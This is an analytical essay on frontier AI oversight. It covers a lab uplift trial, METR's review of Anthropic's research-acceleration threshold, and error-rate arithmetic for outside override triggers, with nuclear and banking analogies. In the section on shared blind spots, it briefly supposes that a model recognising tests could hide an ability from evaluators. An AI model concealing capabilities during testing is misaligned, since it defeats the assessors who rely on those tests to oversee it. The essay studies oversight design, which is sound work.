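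Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance would produce. The models available included Claude Opus 4, so the trial is close to a direct check on Anthropic's May 2025 decision. It gives some support to the view that the safeguards responded to a false alarm.

The models seem to have been less useful in practice than their test scores suggested. They often gave wrong answers about which DNA pieces and materials to use, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The participants also got less out of the models than an expert might have. Two in five never uploaded an image to a model. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

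Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 percent and 63 percent, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis combining all five laboratory tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with slight harm, no effect or a large benefit.

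The trial was too small to show more because the work proved much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. With so few people finishing, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so they could have missed a real effect, just as a capability test can miss a real ability. On the same assumptions, an 80 percent chance would have required roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

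The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to acquire materials in secret or combine the steps into one project, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. But they had only about 156 hours, whereas the amateur in Karnofsky's tripwire has six months. A threshold may also depend on what the most talented or determined few can do, rather than the average novice. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models and better tools could help more. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, so a company that waited for such evidence before each determination would usually get results for models it had already replaced.

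## The dispute over Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold in 2026

The laboratory trial gave some reason to think that Anthropic had reacted to a false alarm. In 2026, Anthropic and METR disagreed over a possible case of the opposite error, in which a trigger failed to fire after the company's models had crossed a threshold. METR had by then seen a good deal of Anthropic's private evidence, so the case bears directly on whether an outside reviewer catches a crossing that the company's own assessment misses.

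### What the threshold measures

A model crosses the research-acceleration threshold if it doubles the pace of progress in AI research, so that the company makes two years' progress in one. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warns that extreme and risky abilities could appear suddenly if AI greatly accelerates further AI development.

Whether progress has "doubled" depends on the baseline, and the baselines in this dispute differ. Anthropic's policy defines a "highly capable" model relative to the pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic compared how fast its research was going with how fast it would go without AI. METR mainly compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

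These comparisons can give different answers. A company that hires many more researchers may move faster than it did a year ago even if AI contributes nothing. AI may also double the pace of research that would otherwise have slowed because the easy ideas had run out, in which case progress would look no faster than before.

METR calls the research-acceleration threshold an early warning threshold, meaning it should be triggered while the danger is still some way off. If Anthropic misses the crossing, it loses time to prepare, but this need not lead to a catastrophe. That time is scarce, though, because when progress is twice as fast, a three-month delay allows as much progress as six months did before.

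Crossing the threshold would not by itself stop development, as crossing OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement would.

### The February report and its staff survey

The disagreement began with a claim in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR found too little support for this claim. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model.

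METR thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters more in a small survey.

METR also objected, anticipating the later dispute, that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. Even if Anthropic was right that Opus 4.6 could not do a researcher's whole job, that would not have shown how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

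METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence from outside the report. It had evaluated Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. In this first round, METR therefore relied on its own independent tests as well as its review of the company's argument.

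METR recommended a larger survey with more finely graded answers and other evidence that might give earlier warning. It also wrote a second version of its review to match changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. So the review seems to have prompted corrections, though it did not change the conclusion.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report, covering February to July, on August 14. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from ai.rud.is, said that the company's best task-based tests of research ability were saturated by then, and judged that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" with noticeably less conviction than before. Without useful test scores, the risk assessment depended more on the company's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its work.

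Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the public version of that estimate. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software, and AI was making the company's research significantly faster. But Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the research's speed, so its models were below the threshold.

Anthropic had been less certain in a private version of the report, which METR read (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using other figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than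 two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. A determination that depends on whether such a number falls above or below the threshold is therefore close to arbitrary.

Anthropic's wording is partly defensible. Its best guess was below two, and it suspected that the guess was on the high side. It reported that guess, so readers who wanted only the company's most likely value got it. But the public version left out how close the value was to the threshold and how easily it could be wrong.

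For an early-warning threshold, that omission matters more than the estimate. If Anthropic had treated uncertainty as it did when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, its private admission that the acceleration might exceed a factor of two would have been a strong reason to treat the threshold as crossed. Instead, Anthropic treated the threshold as not crossed because its best guess was slightly below it.

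METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Still, the sentence about possibly exceeding two seems unlikely to have helped a competitor much, and it has since become public.

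### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's own assessment ran from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time people worked on it and held around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark results for unreleased models, records of how much computing power went into different parts of training, and its forecasts for future models. METR also saw figures on staffing and AI use. Brinsa writes that the access was better than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

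This made METR more dependent on Anthropic's evidence than it had been in the first round. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic had produced nearly all the data. If Anthropic had tested its models badly or left something out, METR might not have noticed.

The unreleased models still made a large difference. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones by the code names METR received. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. METR dated unreleased models from the day they became available to most employees, to place them on the same timeline as public releases.

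Anthropic's internal models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, when the company introduced Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone could have argued this from the public models alone. Product launches would therefore have given an outsider only weak evidence of a lasting acceleration, which someone with access to the company's records could see continuing.

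METR does not seem to have set out to find this result. It thought beforehand that a clear acceleration would be surprising, since research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. Mowshowitz adds that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up the work by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

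### How METR arrived at about twofold

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. This lets researchers compare models over a longer period than any single benchmark allows.

METR then found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Progress in the past year therefore amounts to about two years of progress at the earlier rate.

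| Analysis by METR | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same question with other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. A different assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Even the narrower confidence interval has the threshold of two well inside it and, taken at face value, makes a true value above two nearly as likely as one below.

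According to Bot Mutiny, the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Acceleration is measured by dividing by that earlier rate, so if the true earlier rate had been a quarter higher, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

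Other considerations raise the estimate. Some growth rates appeared to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work. The newest internal models also made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. However, the index favours tasks whose answers a computer can check, and much research is not like that. Lorica (2026) says in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work, but still considers the central finding significant.

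The team relied partly on judgement. Most members concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Others disagreed, and the majority's conclusion relied partly on evidence that METR could not publish. Careful people can therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence in an outside assessment, as they can within the company.

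### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR confidently rejected the explanation that progress had accelerated because Anthropic was buying computing power at an increasing rate. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. METR described this estimate as subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

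The interviews support more than one explanation of the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but AI let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause. METR heard that AI mostly helped people with their research and did little entirely on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change.

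In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, Anthropic employees said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in their own work. The Indian Express notes that this was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, much as it had the February survey.

A twelvefold gain in an individual's work can be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. Suppose half of a project's time goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for training runs that AI does not shorten. The project would then take about 54 percent as long, which is 1.85 times as fast. Speeding up the first half further would hardly help, because the waiting time alone would keep the project from going more than twice as fast.

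METR looked for such bottlenecks in research ideas, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found no evidence of an important one over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, so it wasn't confident it had found them all.

### Whether the July models had crossed the threshold

METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the same day as the acceleration assessment. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

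The two findings are compatible because the threshold is supposed to be reached before models become dangerous. If the pace of research doubles, a company may soon have much more capable models and less time to prepare for them, even if the models already in use are safe enough.

The cautious word "plausible" is justified because the threshold concerns only acceleration that AI causes, whereas the 1.9 estimate covers acceleration from every cause. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, its share is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold. METR's rounder figure of two would give 1.8, which is also below it.

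That calculation probably understates AI's effect, because researchers were already using AI in 2024 and 2025. The right comparison is with research that uses no AI, which would give a higher number. The interviews and surveys also suggested to METR that AI was doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic's policy uses an older baseline, the average pace from 2018 to 2024. If AI was already advancing faster than that in 2024 and 2025, then a doubling since October 2025 is more than a doubling of the older pace.

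Ajeya Cotra's view that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold is reasonable, but it depends on choices that the evidence doesn't settle. Anthropic could have used the same evidence to argue that it was slightly below the threshold. To settle the question, the threshold's wording would have to specify which baseline applies, how to separate AI's contribution from other causes, and what to do when the estimate is too uncertain to decide.

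METR also had evidence that was not available to Anthropic in July. Models 3 and 4, which finished training after the August report came out, helped show that the acceleration was lasting. But Anthropic already had the figures behind METR's calculation of 1.97, and it had written that the true value might be above two.

Anthropic's and METR's central estimates were close, so their main disagreement was about how to treat doubt. METR found that Anthropic's public wording made a borderline case look clearer than the company itself believed it was. It did not find an ability that Anthropic had overlooked. Only someone who had read both versions could have found the discrepancy, and better benchmarks would not have revealed it.

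### What the redactions concealed

Readers outside Anthropic can check only part of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the risk. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

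Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected. According to KSL, they also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of several bottlenecks, so readers cannot judge one of the most important forecasts in the assessment.

METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The missing pages would therefore not necessarily prove METR right. The public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR itself put it.

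Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. He wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that METR had examined. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, called this a trade-off, and said that Anthropic was still weighing it.

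His argument is a good reason to hide research methods but a weaker reason to hide the size of the effect, since a rival learns much less from a number than from a method. It also doesn't explain why METR should be the only outsider to see the evidence. A second assessor could examine the same material under the same confidentiality rules and say whether it agreed, without publishing any of it.

### What the outside check changed

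In November, Anthropic made its own determination, based on models it expected to have in the future. This does not settle METR's finding about the July models, because a company can prepare for what its next models will do without conceding that it drew the line wrongly in August. Anthropic's documents from that period include stock-market filings of November 2 and November 10 and the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9.

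Anthropic's own figures might have led it to the same determination without METR, even though METR's publications came between the first of those filings and the system card. In August, Anthropic had already conceded in a private report that its acceleration might exceed two. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model.

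The November 2 filing doesn't prove that Anthropic acted independently, even though it came three days before METR published. METR had finished its work at the company on October 29, and Anthropic had to see the findings before publication in order to redact them. McCandlish's agreement with many of METR's conclusions carries some weight because he is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, but it came afterward and doesn't show whether either organization persuaded the other.

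Anthropic's commercial interests don't settle the question either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the company's filing for its public share offering and finds that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. Anthropic also claims in the filing that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Investors could therefore see reaching the threshold as a sign that the plan is working. This gave Anthropic less commercial reason to deny the acceleration than a company would have to deny that its product could help terrorists, though Anthropic still had a reason to avoid safeguards that might slow it down.

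McCandlish announced on November 5 that Anthropic would take new steps to strengthen its safety and security practices. He did not name the steps, but said that Anthropic's forthcoming analysis of its own pace would also cover where it stood under its Responsible Scaling Policy. To judge the practical effect of the determination, an assessor would have to compare the new steps with Anthropic's earlier practices.

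Anthropic's two promises to delay probably have little effect for now. They cover both a highly capable model Anthropic already has and one it expects imminently, so a determination about future models could make them relevant. But both promises also depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and OpenAI is working toward its own automated researcher. So Anthropic could agree entirely with METR about the pace of research and still have no duty to delay.

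The clearest effect of METR's work was to give the public more information. Before November, the public had Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Afterwards, it also had METR's estimate, with its range of uncertainty, and had learned that Anthropic had been less sure in private. Mowshowitz says the assessment led many people to expect advanced AI sooner, although he thinks they should have expected this already.

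This correction came too late to affect how Anthropic handled the July models. By the time METR published, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models. At twice the old pace, the 16 weeks since July 15 had brought about as much progress as 32 weeks at the earlier rate. A faster review would have required access before Anthropic published its risk report, when METR could still have objected to the wording.

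More authority would not have removed the difficulty either. If METR had held a fire-only override, it would have had to decide whether a plausible crossing was enough to use it. METR's published verdict might not have met a standard that required an assessor to find a crossing more likely than not. Anthropic's private report would have been enough to fire the trigger in August, before METR had finished its first week of interviews, if the standard were only that nobody could rule a crossing out.

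## Weighing misses against false alarms when several signals can fire

How sure an assessor should be before firing a trigger depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A second check catches some dangerous models that the first one misses, but it also stops some harmless models that the first would have let through. Whether the second check is worth adding depends on how often each check errs, whether the two tend to err on the same models, and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

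### How combining checks changes the error rates

Suppose a company's own check misses 20 percent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of harmless ones. Suppose also that an outside check has the same error rates and that the two checks err independently. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the error rates of real capability tests, so the pattern of the results matters more than the exact values.

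Suppose two independent checks each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless ones. If either check can fire the trigger, only 4 percent of dangerous models get through (0.2 × 0.2), but 19 percent of harmless models set off a false alarm (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If both checks must agree, false alarms drop to 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), but the trigger misses 36 percent of dangerous models (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). With a third check of the same quality, the rule could require any two of the three to agree.

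| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two may fire | 4% | 19% |
| Both of two must agree | 36% | 1% |
| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 2.8% |

An override that can only fire a trigger moves a company from the first row to the second. Giving an outsider a veto, the power to hold a trigger back, moves the company to the third row and nearly doubles the misses. If an outside body makes every determination, the company stays in the first row, but with the outside body's error rates instead of its own.

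Requiring two of three independent checks to agree produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than relying on one check, but finding three that are really independent is difficult.

The overall error rates also depend on how many outsiders can fire the trigger. If five bodies with these error rates could each fire it alone, together they would miss almost no dangerous models but raise false alarms on 41 percent of harmless ones. A law that gave several agencies and nonprofits a fire-only override would therefore need to require some of them to agree before the trigger fired.

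### Shared blind spots

Misses fall from 20 percent to 4 percent only if the two checks err independently. If they missed the same models, the outside check would catch nothing new and the miss rate would stay at 20 percent. A correlation of 0.5 puts the miss rate halfway between these extremes, at 12 percent. The outside check then catches 40 percent of the dangerous models that the company misses, instead of 80 percent.

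False alarms overlap as well, so with the same correlation the two checks together stop 14.5 percent of harmless models instead of 19 percent. An outside check that resembles the company's own therefore catches fewer additional dangerous models than an independent check would, but it also stops fewer additional harmless ones.

Capability tests are likely to make correlated errors for several reasons. Two teams may both fail to draw out a model's full abilities, or both overlook the same threat. A model that recognises tests could hide an ability from both teams. Assessors who rely on a company's data, as METR largely did at Anthropic, will usually repeat any mistake in it.

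An outside check can be more useful if its misses are independent of the company's, even if it is less accurate. Suppose an outside check misses half of all dangerous models, compared with the company's 20 percent, but the two sets of misses are independent. Together they would miss 10 percent, which is better than the 12 percent left by the more accurate but correlated check. This is a reason to take crude evidence such as incident reports seriously, although they arrive after some of the harm has occurred.

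### How likely danger must be before someone fires

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, given everything the checks have found. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × M, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × F. Firing is the cheaper choice when

*p* > F / (F + M)

The probability threshold for raising an alarm is 1/21, or 4.8 percent, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and 1/5, or 20 percent, if it is 4 times as bad.

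To apply the rule to the invented example, suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that the checks are independent. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the company's check misses 20 of them. The outside check catches 16 of those 20. The company's check passes 810 of the 900 harmless models, and the outside check fires on 81 of these. So the outside check fires on 97 models that the company has cleared, of which 16, or 16.5 percent, are dangerous.

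| What the two checks find | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Both fire | 88% |
| Only one fires | 16.5% |
| Neither fires | 0.5% |

A 16.5 percent chance that a model is dangerous is enough to fire the override if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is 4 times as bad. The break-even point is about five times, because the override stops 81 harmless models for every 16 dangerous ones. People who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether to fire if they weigh misses and false alarms differently.

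The same 16.5 percent applies when the company's check fires and the outside check does not. If the two checks are equally accurate, anyone who thinks misses are bad enough to justify a fire-only override has the same reason to reject a veto. Someone who thinks a miss is only three times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the veto.

Correlation between the checks' mistakes can change this calculation. If it affects misses and false alarms equally, the checks disagree half as often, but the chance of danger when they disagree stays the same. If the checks tend to miss the same dangerous models but raise false alarms independently, the override catches 8 dangerous models instead of 16 and still stops 81 harmless ones. A model that sets off only the outside check then has a 9 percent chance of being dangerous, and a miss must be at least about ten times as bad as a false alarm to justify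 firing.

The result also depends on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. If one in a hundred were dangerous, a lone outside alarm would mean a 1.8 percent chance of danger, and a miss would have to be about 56 times as bad as a false alarm to justify acting on it. The outside body could therefore be justified in firing often on a company's most advanced models but not in firing on ordinary ones with the same test results.

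Familiar standards of proof correspond to particular values of the bar. Requiring a crossing to be more likely than not sets the bar at 50 percent, which makes sense only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. "Cannot rule out", taken literally, sets it close to zero, which makes sense only if the danger is so great that false alarms hardly matter.

The bar also depends on what happens when the trigger fires, because extra testing is far less disruptive than a long halt. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the research-acceleration threshold. That finding could justify more monitoring and faster work on safeguards without justifying a halt to development.

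The formula assumes that firing prevents the harm. If safeguards would prevent only half of it, then half of M should count, and the bar in the 20-times case rises from 4.8 to 9.1 percent. The worry about competitors can be handled the same way, since halting one company prevents less harm if another is about to release an equally dangerous model.

Setting F and M is as much a political choice as a technical one. Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs behind any acceptable level of risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to make these choices. They also warn that companies may be tempted to produce low estimates if their estimated risk must stay under a limit, and they would use such limits to inform decisions but not to settle them.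 The same caution applies to this formula, because whoever estimates *p* can largely decide the outcome.

Companies have published little of the information needed to apply the rule to them. All twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. The paper also found that most frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. An outsider therefore can't work out where a company sets its threshold or what it will do when its own experts disagree.

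### Temporary holds and appeals

A fire-only override produces more false alarms because nobody can correct them. An appeal would make correction possible. The outside check could place a hold on a model that the company has cleared, and a third, equally accurate check would then decide whether to make the hold permanent. In the invented example, the third check would release 73 of the 81 harmless models and 3 of the 16 dangerous ones.

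| Arrangement | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models stopped for good |
|---|---|---|
| Company's check alone | 20% | 10% |
| Fire-only override, no appeal | 4% | 19% |
| Fire-only override with an appeal | 7.2% | 10.9% |

With the appeal, misses fall by almost two thirds compared with the company acting alone, while permanent false alarms rise by less than one percentage point. The drawbacks are that harmless models are delayed until the appeal releases them, and that the appeal releases a few dangerous models by mistake. If a miss were more than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm, these mistaken releases would outweigh the benefit of having an appeal.

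These results hold only if the third check is independent of the other two. If the company could appeal to a reviewer who repeated the company's tests, that reviewer would release every model the company had cleared, and misses would go back to 20 percent. An appeal to the company's board based on the company's evidence would have nearly the same effect. A second outside laboratory with different methods would be much better.

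The hold also has to give someone time to gather new evidence. If nobody runs a new test during the hold, the chance that the model is dangerous is still 16.5 percent on the last day, and the decision is no easier. This favours short holds tied to particular experiments. For example, an assessor might ask for 30 days to repeat a cyber test with better tools and say in advance which result would end the hold.

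The hold, like the deadline under a consent rule, should lapse only if the company has supplied what the assessor asked for. Any extension could require a second body's approval. If using the model inside the company is dangerous, the hold would also have to cover internal use.

### Assessors who take the blame only for misses

The example assumes a fixed false-alarm rate for the outside check, but assessors can choose how readily they raise an alarm. Assessors who are blamed only for misses will tend to raise alarms too readily, and the formula gives a rough idea of how large this effect can be.

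Suppose a miss does 4 times as much harm as a false alarm, so the right threshold for firing a trigger is a 20 percent chance of danger. An assessor who feels only a tenth of the harm from a false alarm will act as though a miss were 40 times as bad, and will fire the trigger at anything above 2.4 percent. The company has the opposite bias. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the right threshold is 4.8 percent, but a company that feels only a tenth of the harm from a miss will use 33 percent. At a 16.5 percent chance of danger, the assessor in the first case wrongly fires the trigger, and the company in the second fails to fire it when it should.

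An overcautious assessor's alarms also become less informative. If it lowered its bar until it missed only 10 percent of dangerous models but fired on 30 percent of harmless ones, a lone alarm from it would mean a 7 percent chance of danger instead of 16.5 percent. People would start to ignore its alarms. An appeal would help by adding to the assessor's record any hold that later evidence did not support. The assessor could also be required to state a probability each time, so that others could check whether about one in ten of the models it rated at 10 percent turned out to be dangerous. With only a handful of models a year, though, it would take a long time to collect enough cases for that check to be informative.

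The same bias makes a veto less risky than you would expect from the error rates, because an assessor who fears blame for misses will rarely use one. But it also makes the veto less useful to a company that has stopped a harmless model by mistake.

### The Salem reactor in 1983

The Salem 1 nuclear reactor in New Jersey had two circuit breakers that could each shut it down alone. The power that held the control rods above the core ran through both breakers, so opening either one would cut the power and drop the rods into the core.

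*LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that on February 22, 1983, both breakers failed to open when the automatic system signalled them. The operators shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later because the water level in the steam generators was falling fast. Investigators looked into why the operators had acted but overlooked the automatic system's failure. Three days later both breakers failed again, and this time 25 seconds passed before the operators acted. No one discovered the first failure until after the second.

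In both breakers, a latch stuck in the part that should have opened them automatically. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes this to wear from improper maintenance. The NRC's analysis of the events already allowed for such shared faults. It assumed that the first breaker would fail about 1.5 times in 1,000 attempts and that, when it did, the second would also fail 19 percent of the time. If the failures were independent, both breakers would fail together about twice in a million attempts. Under the NRC's assumption, they would do so more than 100 times as often.

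The manual shutdown worked because the operators' switch also sent power to a separate device, the shunt trip, which could open the same breakers. If the switch had only repeated the automatic signal to the part that was stuck, the operators' decision would have had no effect. An outside AI assessor could face a similar problem if they can fire a trigger only by asking the company to carry out its own procedures. OpenAI's staff noticed alarming behaviour in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but the testing continued. An override works only if whoever receives it has both the duty and the means to act.

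The first failure at Salem also shows how a successful intervention can hide a broken trigger. An AI company that adds safeguards as a precaution may never ask whether its own tests should have required them. After Salem, the NRC made plants show that they would properly analyse unplanned shutdowns before restarting. An AI company could similarly work out, after every override, why its own check did not fire.

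The regulator also required plants from two of the main manufacturers to connect the shunt trip to the automatic system, and all plants to test each way of shutting down separately. A later rule, the NRC's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, covers reactors that fail to shut down automatically when something goes wrong. It requires backup equipment that differs from the normal shutdown system all the way from the sensors' output to the device that acts, though the backup may use the same sensors.

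The rule did not require complete independence. Waterford Steam Electric Station's *Compliance with 10CFR50.62* (1988) lists a shutdown system, a way of stopping the turbine and equipment for starting emergency cooling, all of which had to differ from the existing system "to the extent reasonable and practicable". The requirements depended on the type of reactor and its maker. According to an NRC staff paper, the most common comment on the proposed rule was that no rule was needed.

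According to the NRC's record of a meeting about the Salem findings, W. Kerr raised a good objection by asking how a different shutdown system addressed a problem caused by poor maintenance and management. A plant that neglects its first system may neglect its second one too. For AI, this is an argument for having different people run the second check, since a careless safety team could make the same mistakes with both sets of tests.

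The comparison with AI has limits. A needless reactor shutdown usually loses some electricity, while a missed one can damage the core, so letting either signal trigger a shutdown is an easy choice. A halt to an AI model can last months, and its benefit is harder to see. Engineers can also test a breaker repeatedly, but nobody can deliberately make a model dangerous to check whether a capability test detects it, except in artificial experiments. The people who intervened at Salem were the plant's own operators, so the events there support having a second way to trigger a shutdown but are little evidence on whether an outsider should control it.

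### US bank capital triggers in 2008

American banking law is a closer parallel to the dispute over AI, because it combines a fixed trigger with something like a fire-only override. After the bank failures of the 1980s, Congress passed a law in 1991 that sorts banks into five categories by capital, their own money that absorbs losses. A bank that falls below the minimum has to stop paying dividends, limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. These requirements take effect without any decision by a regulator. Once a bank's capital is almost gone, supervisors generally have to close it within 90 days.

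Supervisors can also move a bank down one category for being in an unsafe condition or refusing to correct an unsafe practice, even if its capital is sufficient. This power can only make the treatment stricter. The Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, in their *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), found that only one regulator had used it, and only twice, between January 2006 and March 2010, a period that included the worst of the financial crisis.

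Supervisors often saw trouble long before the capital trigger fired, so a failure to notice it does not explain the lack of use. Figures showing this come from the inspectors general and from *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Signal for banks that later failed | Median time before failure | What followed |
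|---|---|---|
| Supervisors put the bank on a watch list | 631 days | Closer scrutiny |
| Examiners gave it one of the two worst ratings | 275 days | Usually formal action, at the regulator's discretion |
| Capital fell below the minimum | 107 days | Restrictions required by law |

These medians come from different samples of failed banks, but the order is clear. Warnings based on judgement came earlier, and the law attached its firmest consequences to the warning that came last.

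The capital trigger did well if judged only by how often it was wrong. Of the 295 banks that failed from January 2006 to September 2010, 270 had fallen below the minimum first, so the trigger missed 25, or 8.5 percent. Another 299 banks fell below the minimum but did not fail in that period. Most of them were still in trouble at the end, and only 30 had clearly recovered. Even those 30 may not have been false alarms, because the restrictions might have saved them. Similarly, if AI safeguards prevent an attack, the model may look as though it was never dangerous.

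Although accurate, the trigger fired too late to serve its main purpose of protecting the deposit insurance fund. All 270 banks that failed after triggering it caused losses to the fund, typically more than a quarter of the bank's assets. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO found that these losses were only 1 to 3 percentage points lower than at failed banks that had never triggered it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

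Capital was a late signal partly because it fell suddenly. Among 108 failed banks that the inspectors general reviewed, 20 went from adequate capital to the lowest category, skipping the two in between. A similar jump in an AI model's abilities would defeat an alert like Google's, which depends on steady improvement.

Banks also supplied the capital figures, which were often too high. Half of the banks with the worst rating under one regulator had to make material corrections to their reports between 2008 and November 2010. The corrections generally reduced reported capital, and most followed an examination. When a fixed rule relies on a company's own numbers, errors in those numbers will affect the result until someone else checks them.

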